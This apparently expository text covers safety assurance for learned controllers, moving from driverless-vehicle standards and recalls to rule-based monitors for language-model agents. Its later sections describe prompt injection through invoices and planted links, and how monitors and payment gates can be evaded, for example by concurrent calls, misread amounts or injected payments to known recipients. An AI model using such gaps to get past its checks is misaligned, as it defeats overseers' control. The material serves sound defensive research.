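If the description of the scene leaves out a pedestrian, formally correct reasoning from it can still lead to a collision. Zheng and colleagues therefore propose recording each item in the description with its uncertainty, its source and the conditions in which it is valid. They also advise against merging proofs, test results and field data into one confidence score, because these support different kinds of claim.

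Planning, testing and monitoring would all use the same description of the scene. This makes it less likely that two parts interpret a distance differently, but it also allows a common-cause failure. If the description omits a pedestrian, both the planner and the monitor will miss that pedestrian. A separate obstacle detector with its own sensors, connected directly to the monitor, would reduce this risk.

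The stack is a research agenda, and Zheng and colleagues report no experiments with it. Parts of it already exist, including verified emergency braking with a learned controller and drones that choose landing sites by reasoning over explicit descriptions of the ground. Zheng and colleagues list four main unsolved problems, including how to combine the different kinds of evidence into a justified claim about a whole system.

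## Approval, field evidence and software changes

An assessor from outside the design team usually has to judge the safety case, before or after the system enters service. The assessor typically wants to know what conditions the system is meant for, what could go wrong in them, which part prevents each accident, and how rigorously engineers developed that part. For a hybrid controller, the hardest question is whether the makers still have to prove anything about the network if the monitor is good.

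The assessor's power depends on the industry. Aviation regulators approve a design before it carries passengers. In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator, NHTSA, acts afterwards through investigations and recalls. Some states, including California, also require permits for driverless cars.

Four published documents cover many of the issues in approving these controllers. ASTM F3269 covers run-time assurance, the aviation term for designs like Simplex. ISO 26262 covers faults in the electronics and software of cars, UL 4600 covers safety cases for vehicles without drivers, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles. The European regulator EASA has been developing its own guidance on machine learning in aviation, and the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been writing a joint process standard for it, ARP6983/ED-324.

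| Document | Status | Can a monitor replace proof about the network? |
|---|---|---|
| ASTM F3269 | Published in 2017, revised in 2021 | Yes, if the monitor, switch and backup are themselves trustworthy |
| ISO 26262 | Second edition, 2018 | Largely, if the network and its checker are independent |
| UL 4600 | Third edition, 2023 | Yes, if the safety case justifies it |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in 2024 as a specification, a step below a full standard | It counts as one measure among several |
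| EASA guidance | Concept paper in 2024, proposed rules in 2025 | It can cover the risk that remains after other work on the network |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Still a draft in 2025 | It can reduce the rigour required of the network |

None of the six requires a mathematical proof about a neural network. Any evidence they require about the network itself mostly concerns its training data, training process and test results.

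### Moving the burden to the checker

ASTM F3269 follows the Simplex theorem closely. It allows a "complex function" that nobody can fully verify to fly the aircraft if engineers develop the monitor, its inputs, the switch and the recovery function as rigorously as the hazard requires.

ISO 26262 reaches a similar result by dividing a requirement. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily a driver could control it. The rating gives an integrity level from A to D, with D the strictest. QM, or ordinary quality management, ranks below A. Two independent parts can share a level D requirement at levels C and A, B and B, or D and QM.

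For the shuttle, engineers would probably assign level D to the monitor, the backup and the brakes, and only QM to the planner, however large its network. The levels mostly describe how rigorously engineers work, so engineers can't reach level D by multiplying the failure rates of two level B parts. They also have to show that no shared cause can make both parts fail. A camera that feeds both the planner and the monitor has to meet level D itself.

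This moves the difficulty to perception. If the monitor gets its obstacle data from a neural network, that network inherits level D, and relaxing the planner's level doesn't change that. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, so a detector that works as designed but can't detect obstacles in fog falls under a companion standard, ISO 21448.

UL 4600 is less prescriptive. It lists topics that a safety case must address but sets no pass mark. A manufacturer can rely on a monitor if the safety case covers what the monitor might fail to detect. EASA puts more weight on the network. It expects "learning assurance", which includes evidence that the training data represent the operating conditions and that the trained network performs well on new data. A monitor with a conventional backup can then compensate for what engineers still can't explain or assure.

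### The F-16's override

The US Air Force has used an override called the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on its F-16 fighters since 2014. The system continuously predicts the path the jet would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up hard, and compares this path with a stored terrain map. When the predicted path comes too close to the ground, the system takes the controls, performs the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot.

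The untrusted controller here is the pilot, who may be disoriented or unconscious, but the logic is the same as the shuttle's. The designers' requirements, in order of priority, were to do no harm, not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Collision avoidance came last because pilots would have switched off a system that kept interrupting low-level flying. The system therefore waits until almost the last moment at which its manoeuvre can still prevent a collision.

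By 2019, the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, had credited Auto GCAS with saving eight pilots and seven aircraft. In one 2016 case, a student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona, and the system pulled the jet out of its dive.

That record is strong evidence that the override prevents deaths, but weak evidence of how often it fails. Seven successes without a failure are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a miss rate of up to 35%, and a list of saves leaves out any crash the system should have prevented. The better reason to trust the override is that hills don't move, so it needs only an accurate map and the jet's own position and motion, and doesn't have to recognise anything. It offers no protection against an unmapped tower. The shuttle's monitor has to detect its obstacles, so the F-16's success doesn't show that the shuttle's monitor will work.

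### The school-bus recall

After release, a system encounters situations its makers did not test. For robotaxis, some of the results are public because companies have to explain recalls to NHTSA.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo describes how a software update sometimes made its cars pass stopped school buses. The cars already had a feature to keep them from holding up priority vehicles, including buses. The release of August 20, 2025, which Waymo deployed broadly in mid-September, changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

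The first known case was on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed a stopped school bus. Waymo found it through its own monitoring. In October, its engineers investigated a rise in such events and identified the cause. By then NHTSA had opened an investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), in response to media reports. Waymo updated the cars between November 5 and 17 and filed the recall of 3,067 vehicles on December 10. It reported 12 related citations and no collisions.

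The filing supports the conclusion that the software gave the requirement "don't hold up the bus" priority over "stay stopped for the bus". It doesn't establish whether a written rule or a learned component set that priority. It also doesn't mention the validation layer that Waymo described in 2026, which checks trajectories against traffic laws. That layer may not have existed yet, or it may have approved the manoeuvre.

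The incidents continued, and the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 24 violations by mid-January 2026, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. On November 6, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the agency found most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo completed the fix. The agency will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

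The fix didn't end the problem, but it may have reduced it. About eight weeks passed between the first known event and the end of the update, and about 38 more passed before the query, not counting 12 weeks of summer holidays. Even if the weekly rate had fallen by three quarters after the fix, more than half of all incidents would have come after it. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that NHTSA's summary keeps the total confidential, so outsiders can't calculate the rate. NHTSA's query also doesn't establish that the fix failed.

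At least one later incident unfolded differently. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of the incident, which happened in Austin on January 12. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

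According to this account, the car waited until a human assistant gave it a wrong answer, so reordering its priorities wouldn't have been enough. The design assumed the assistant would be right, and that assumption needs evidence just as the reliability of the brakes does. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no school-bus citations since March. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) also reports this statement. The lack of citations is encouraging, but citations don't capture every violation, and the September 22 event did not lead to one. Knowing how many stopped buses the cars met would make the claim much easier to judge. By the rule of three, 3,000 encounters without a violation would show a rate below 1 in 1,000. If each of the 2,895 cars met one stopped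 bus a week, the fleet would reach 3,000 encounters in just over a week.

### Floods, smoke, closed lanes and hand signals

Waymo's flooded-road recall involved a different kind of failure, in which the car detected the hazard but responded wrongly. On April 20, 2026, an empty car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. It is unclear from the filing whether the software lacked a requirement to stop or gave that requirement too low a priority.

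The recall covered 3,791 vehicles and software dating back to March 2022. Comparing a new release with the previous one is a standard way to catch faults that an update introduces, but it could have missed this problem because both versions might have behaved the same way.

As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the operating domain, using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads that were likely to flood. This approach depends on predicting where water will collect. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when NHTSA acknowledged the recall and required an amended report.

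Zoox's smoke recall concerned perception, at least in part. On June 20, an empty Zoox robotaxi drove into a Las Vegas fire scene that had no cones around it. It braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), Zoox states that its software "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke" in certain situations. This wording doesn't distinguish between failing to detect the smoke and failing to respond to it. The filing also doesn't identify whether the main software or the separate collision checker triggered the hard braking. If it was the checker, the event would be partial evidence in the checker's favour. Zoox found no similar events and released an update on July 15.

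Waymo filed two more recalls in November. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the first covers all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, after eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. In another incident, a car tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. By the time Waymo filed the recall, cars entering construction zones had led to California's freeway ban, and Waymo had halted freeway rides nationwide because of them.

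According to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026), the update for Waymo's earlier construction-zone recall began on June 16, months before the autumn incidents. The update was evidently not enough to keep the cars out of closed lanes. But a rolling roadblock has no cones or closure signs, so the incidents may not all have the same cause. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries and is still working on a remedy.

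The other November recall concerns people directing traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a Waymo car followed an officer's directions, something then blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. Waymo completed an update on November 6. The published account doesn't establish whether the software failed to retain the officer's last signal, which would be a fault in tracking, or treated the signal as no longer applicable, which would be a fault in the rules.

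### What to check again after a change

Each of these remedies changed the software or the operating domain, and any such change can invalidate earlier evidence. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* describes 12 criteria that the company applies before safety-relevant updates, new service areas and new vehicle types. The criteria include having monitoring in place to catch new risks.

Repeating every test after every update would be slow, so engineers trace which claims depend on the part that changed. For the shuttle:

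| Change | Evidence that still holds | What engineers must redo |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained planner | The override's proof, if the acceleration limiter is unchanged | Proofs about the planner's network, and tests with and without the monitor |
| Retrained detector | Brake tests | Detection range, distance errors, and the miss rate of any monitor trained on the old detector's mistakes |
| New or reordered rules | Brake and detector tests | The search for conflicts, and simulations in which the rules compete |
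| Changed monitor | Brake and detector tests | The proof, the limit on running time, and the count of demands |
| Higher speed limit | The method of the proof | The threshold, and brake and detector tests at the new speed |

The change in the last row can require a lot of new testing even though the network stays the same. If the operator raises the shuttle's top speed by 25%, from 20 to 25 m/s, the monitor's threshold rises by about 50%, from 41.5 to 62.2 metres, and the required detection range rises with it. Approaches that tested the detector only up to 43.5 metres provide no evidence about obstacles 60 metres away.

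The school-bus case shows how such tracing can fail. Waymo changed the prediction software, and the fault appeared in an existing feature. That feature relied on an unwritten assumption that the prediction software would rarely judge a car waiting for a school bus to be in the way. An engineer who looked only for changed rules would have found none. A contract for the prediction software could have stated the assumption, and a simulated test with a stopped bus might have exposed it.

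Replaying old recordings through new software takes little effort, but it works better for checking a detector than a planner. If the new planner brakes earlier than the old one did, the recorded traffic behind it does not respond. From that moment, the recording no longer represents what would have happened, and engineers need a simulator in which the other vehicles react.

A team can limit the damage from a bad update by releasing it gradually. Suppose the old version of the planner triggers 20 interventions in 100,000 kilometres, and the new version, installed on a few shuttles, triggers 35 over the same distance on the same routes. If the true rates were equal, there would be only about a 3% chance of the new version triggering at least 35 of the 55 interventions. The team therefore has good reason to halt the release long before it could measure a difference in collisions.

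### Turning logs into evidence

For each intervention, the shuttle should record what the planner proposed, what the monitor measured, when the brakes responded and how much room was left at the end. Engineers can then check whether the intervention was justified and whether the backup performed as assumed in the proof.

The intervention rate may fall because the planner has improved or because the detector has started missing obstacles. Counting interventions can't distinguish between these, because the log has no entry for an obstacle the monitor never detects. Engineers therefore need a separate way to find missed demands. One is to reconstruct each journey afterwards with slower software, which can use the shuttle's clear close-up view of an object to work out where the object was several seconds earlier. If the shuttle was travelling at 20 m/s within 41.5 metres of the object and the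 monitor did nothing, that counts as a missed demand, even if the planner stopped the shuttle in time.

The most useful entries may come from journeys without incidents. UL 4600 includes safety performance indicators, measurements tied to particular claims in the safety case. For the shuttle, one indicator could be the share of full-braking stops with a deceleration below 6 m/s². Earlier tests supported the claim that this share is at most 1 in 10,000. Suppose the fleet then records 12 such stops out of 50,000, and every shuttle stops in time. The rate is 2.4 in 10,000, with a 95% lower bound of 1.4 in 10,000, so the claim is false.

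Engineers should act on that warning rather than wait for a collision. If the weakest of the 12 stops had a deceleration of 5.5 m/s², they could raise the threshold to at least 44.7 metres, plus any allowance for distance errors. They could also lower the speed limit on the roads where the weak stops occurred. They would have to apply the correction to every shuttle on those roads, because all of them rely on the same braking figure.

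## Language-model agents under rule-based monitors

Engineers now build the shuttle's layers into language-model agents, which carry out tasks by making tool calls. A tool call is a request to another program to do something, such as read a file or send a payment. The model proposes each call, a rule engine checks it, and a monitor can then block it, edit it or escalate it to a person.

### What a payment rule guarantees

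Suppose an agent pays a company's bills through a gateway. The written policy allows payments of up to $500, and only to approved accounts. The gateway's check is:

allow if 0 < amount ≤ 500 and recipient ∈ approved accounts

If every payment has to pass this check, no payment over $500 leaves the gateway, whatever the model proposes. As with the shuttle, the proof needs no information about the network, but it does assume that the gateway is the only route to the bank, that the agent cannot edit the list of accounts, and that the gateway and the bank read the amount in the same currency.

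The check can't confirm that the user wanted the payment. If the user asks the agent to pay the plumber $80 and it pays the electrician instead, the payment passes because both accounts are on the list.

The rule also allows 20 payments of $500 in a row. To limit the total to $1,000 a day, the gateway must keep a running total, spent, and permit a payment only if spent + amount ≤ 1,000. The total starts at zero and no permitted payment takes it past 1,000, so by induction it never exceeds the limit.

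That proof assumes the gateway handles one call at a time. If the agent has spent $600 and two $400 payments arrive together, both checks could read $600 and pass, bringing the total to $1,400. The agent could also exceed the limit if the gateway counts only confirmed payments and the bank makes a payment whose confirmation never arrives.

*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes a rule engine with a machine-checked core. The engine avoids the second problem by counting each attempt against the limit before the tool runs. Its proofs assume that calls happen one at a time and that the unverified code connecting the core to the tools is correct. The engine can also require a person's approval and ensure that the agent uses each approval only once, but it can't check whether the person judged correctly.

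Shivakumar and colleagues also show that loosening a rule can break a legitimate task. Suppose an agent has two single-use permissions, the first to pay account B and the second to pay account A, and the gateway uses the first one that fits each payment. The agent can pay A and then B. If someone widens the first permission to cover both accounts, paying A uses it up and the agent can no longer pay B afterwards, though it can pay A twice. In a test on 51 rule changes, their software approved all 21 that kept the legitimate tasks possible and none of the other 30.

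### AgentSpec

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a small language for writing such rules. Each rule has a triggering event, a condition and a response. For example, when an agent is about to transfer money and the recipient isn't a family member, the agent must ask the user first. Other responses stop the agent, run a fixed action or ask the language model to reconsider. The last of these makes safety depend on the model again.

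Researchers tested hand-written rules on several kinds of agent. A simulated household robot carried out dangerous instructions in nine of ten hazard categories without the rules and in none with them. The rules also reduced the share of safe tasks it completed from 58.62% to 54.26%, a loss of about one in 13 of the tasks it could otherwise do.

Another agent wrote and ran code in response to risky instructions. The rules flagged 333 of 364 programs (91%), excluding two categories in which the agent's code didn't contain the requested fault. On inspection, 58 of the flagged programs were harmless.

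Wang and colleagues wrote these rules from descriptions of the risks in the test sets, so the rules may do worse on hazards not covered by those descriptions. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the robot's rules from examples, 95.56% of the actions those rules flagged were dangerous, but they caught only 70.96% of the dangerous cases.

### CaMeL

Many attacks on agents use prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text the agent will read, such as an invoice. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2025, limits what such text can do. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain its design:

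- A privileged model reads the user's trusted request and writes a plan as a short program.
- A quarantined model reads untrusted text. It has no tools and can only return data, such as an account number.
- An interpreter runs the plan and tags every value with its source and with who may read it. Rules check these tags before each tool call.

Suppose the user asks the agent to pay an attached invoice. Hidden text in the invoice can't add a second payment, because the privileged model wrote the plan without seeing that text. But the text could change the account number that the quarantined model returns. A rule that accepts account numbers only from the user would block the altered number. It would also block a legitimate invoice, because that account number also comes from the invoice and not from the user.

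Protection like CaMeL's reduces the number of useful tasks an agent completes. *AgentDojo* is a benchmark that combines everyday tasks with injected instructions. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stops nearly all the benchmark's attacks with comparable task performance. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) reports from the original results that task completion in the main configuration was 77% with CaMeL and 84% without it. Across six model configurations, the loss ranged from 3 to 32 percentage points, so "comparable" describes only the better results.

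CaMeL applies its rules while the plan runs, so it may block a task halfway through. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that Python plans are hard to analyse in advance. CaMeLoT, a system by Nikolaou and colleagues, analyses them conservatively. It turns the plan into a finite model in which loops can repeat any number of times and values of uncertain origin count as untrusted. A model checker then tests this model against requirements that cover the whole plan, such as "get approval before any payment". *Soteria* (2026) describes another system that verifies plans in advance, including by checking that they can't get stuck.

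Nikolaou and colleagues compared CaMeLoT with CaMeL on 97 *AgentDojo* tasks without any attacks. Both systems completed 42 tasks and both blocked 17. On another 16, only one of the two succeeded. In the remaining 22, the plan satisfied the rules and both systems allowed it, but it didn't do what the user had asked.

### VeriGuard

*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the checker. From a request in English, the model drafts a policy function in Python and a contract stating what the function must guarantee. The system resolves ambiguities, with the user's help if available, and tests the function. A program verifier then tries to prove that the function meets the contract, and any failure goes back to the model for correction. The finished function checks the agent's actions at run time.

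They tested it on four kinds of attack with four models. Without a defence, between 49.9% and 63.7% of attacks succeeded on average, depending on the model. VeriGuard reduced this to zero for every model, but so did a simpler guard that just asked a language model whether each action followed the policy. The two differed in how many useful tasks the agent still completed:

| Agent's model | No attack, no guard | Attack, VeriGuard | Attack, language-model guard |
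|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.7% | 63.3% | 40.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.5% | 67.3% | 51.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 70.1% | 57.1% | 44.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.8% | 85.1% | 68.3% |

These results are weak evidence that the proofs helped. When the researchers added VeriGuard's parts one at a time, attack success reached zero before they added formal verification. Attack success and task completion depended heavily on how the guard intervened. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, ending the whole task after a violation stopped every attack, but the agent completed no tasks. Blocking only the offending tool call let it complete 44.6% of tasks. Explaining the violation and asking for a new plan raised this to 62.1% but let 11.9% of attacks succeed. Combining blocking with replanning stopped every attack, and the agent completed 63.3% of tasks.

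The proof also doesn't cover two steps performed by language models. One model writes the contract, so a person still has to check that it expresses the policy. Another extracts the function's arguments from the agent's data at run time. If it records a $5,000 payment as $500, a function that provably rejects anything over $500 will approve it. A payment gateway can avoid this by taking the amount directly from the tool call.

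### Compiling written policies

Yu and colleagues use a language model only to draft the rules. Ordinary software then checks that each rule can work, and the finished gate runs without a language model. The gate takes facts only from the user's messages and from tool results, so the agent can't get a payment approved by claiming that the user agreed to it.

Without checks on the model's drafts, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not have worked. A retail policy required agents to authenticate each customer first, and the model produced a rule that blocked every tool until they had done so, including the two tools that perform authentication.

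On *AgentDojo*, the cost of the gate varied widely between domains:

| Domain | Attacks that succeeded, before and after | Tasks completed without attacks, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% → 0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| Travel | 10.0% → 3.6% | 75.0% → 70.0% |
| Office work | 7.3% → 0% | 87.5% → 65.0% |
| Team messaging | 70.5% → 0% | 90.5% → 14.3% |

In most cases, the gate accepts only targets the user named. Messaging tasks often involve something the agent finds by reading, such as a link a colleague posted, and the rule can't distinguish that link from one an attacker planted.

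The banking rules also accept recipients from the account's transaction history. No payment reached the attacker's account, but in 8 of 288 attack runs the agent sent an injected payment to a known recipient. With a second model, this happened in 11 of 140 runs and involved $41,250. Of that, $40,000 went out as four equal payments in a task where the user had only asked a question. The written policy forbade changes the user hadn't requested, but the gate counted any payment to a known recipient as requested.

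### How agents differ from vehicles

The shuttle's proof relies on equations for its motion, and the water tank's shield relies on a model of how fast the tank fills. Nobody has a comparable model of how a supplier will react to an email, so engineers can prove which messages leave the gateway but usually not what effects those messages will have.

Software agents also often lack a safe fallback. The shuttle can brake, but an agent that stops halfway through changing insurers may leave the company uninsured. Blocking a payment can also do harm, for example if the payment was the insurance premium. Each task may need its own fallback, such as keeping the old policy until the new one starts.

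Harm can also build up when several agents share a resource. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026), a review of AI-run telephone networks, gives the example of one controller that saves energy and another that increases throughput. Each decision can be reasonable, but together they can make the service worse. Similarly, two payment agents that each obey a $1,000 limit can overdraw an account that holds $1,500, unless the gateway checks their combined total.

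In some ways, software is easier to control. The gateway receives the exact command and can often wait for an answer, while the shuttle's monitor has a tenth of a second. Engineers can also try an action before it takes effect. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) runs each command in an isolated copy of the system and keeps its effects only if the rules allow them. The rules also track confidential data from step to step, so they can catch harm that builds up from individually permitted actions. Engineers can prove properties of these rules for action sequences of any length.

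On two benchmarks, Tether stopped every attack within its scope, which excludes attacks that are harmful only because of what the content means. It wrongly blocked 2.3% of legitimate runs on one benchmark and 5.0% on the other.

### Rules and learned judges

A fixed rule can compare a payment amount with a limit, but it can't judge whether the payment makes sense. A language model can attempt this, with some errors. In *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (June 2026), He and Yu try to reduce those errors by having a panel of two to seven models review proposed changes to cloud systems. The models come from different families and have different roles, such as security auditor. Riskier changes go to larger panels.

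He and Yu separate two claims. They prove that no change goes ahead without valid signed votes from the correct panel, assuming that the keys are secure and that every change has to pass the gate. That the panel judges correctly is only a probability, which they estimated from 370 synthetic cases with five runs each:

| Check | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
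| One model reviewing its own proposal | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Panel using a single model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Panel of different models | 0.3% | 3.1% |

Copies of the same model did no better than one model, as expected from a common-cause failure. A simulated mixed panel whose members' failures were fully correlated approved 8.4% of unsafe changes. The researchers wrote the cases and labels themselves, so error rates on real systems may differ.

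A fixed limit can cap the losses from such errors. Suppose a payment judge had the same error rates and the agent proposed 1,000 unwanted payments a year. If the judge missed 0.3% of them, about three would get through, and the $500 limit on each payment would cap the total loss at about $1,500. If it missed 8.4%, about 84 would get through, and the loss could reach $42,000. As with a learned monitor in the shuttle, the judge should be able to add refusals but never overrule the fixed limit.

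### Reading red-team results

A report that no attacks succeeded is hard to interpret without knowing how often the guard had to act. In the banking test, Yu and colleagues recorded no attacker successes in 288 runs. The agent tried to make the attacker's call in only 122 of those runs, and the gate refused it every time. The other 166 runs are evidence only about the agent's behaviour, because the gate had no such call to refuse.

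Even with 122 refusals, the test can't be used to estimate how often the guard would fail in service. The 288 runs combined nine attack goals with 16 tasks, twice each, so many were similar. Real attackers also choose their methods after studying the guard, so their attacks aren't a random sample. Like any unsuccessful search, this one covers only what the testers tried.

Readers also need to know what the benchmark counts as a successful attack. The gate refused every harmful call by one model on the messaging tasks, but *AgentDojo* still reported a 10.5% attack success rate because its scoring program counted attempted calls. In the banking test, the program didn't count the injected payments to known payees, because they hadn't reached the attacker.

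Test conditions can also hide a weakness. Yu and colleagues also tried an attack adapted to the defence, and the gate again refused every call towards the attacker's account. But the gate trusts the transaction history, and attackers in *AgentDojo* can't add entries to it, so neither test shows how the gate performs against someone who can.
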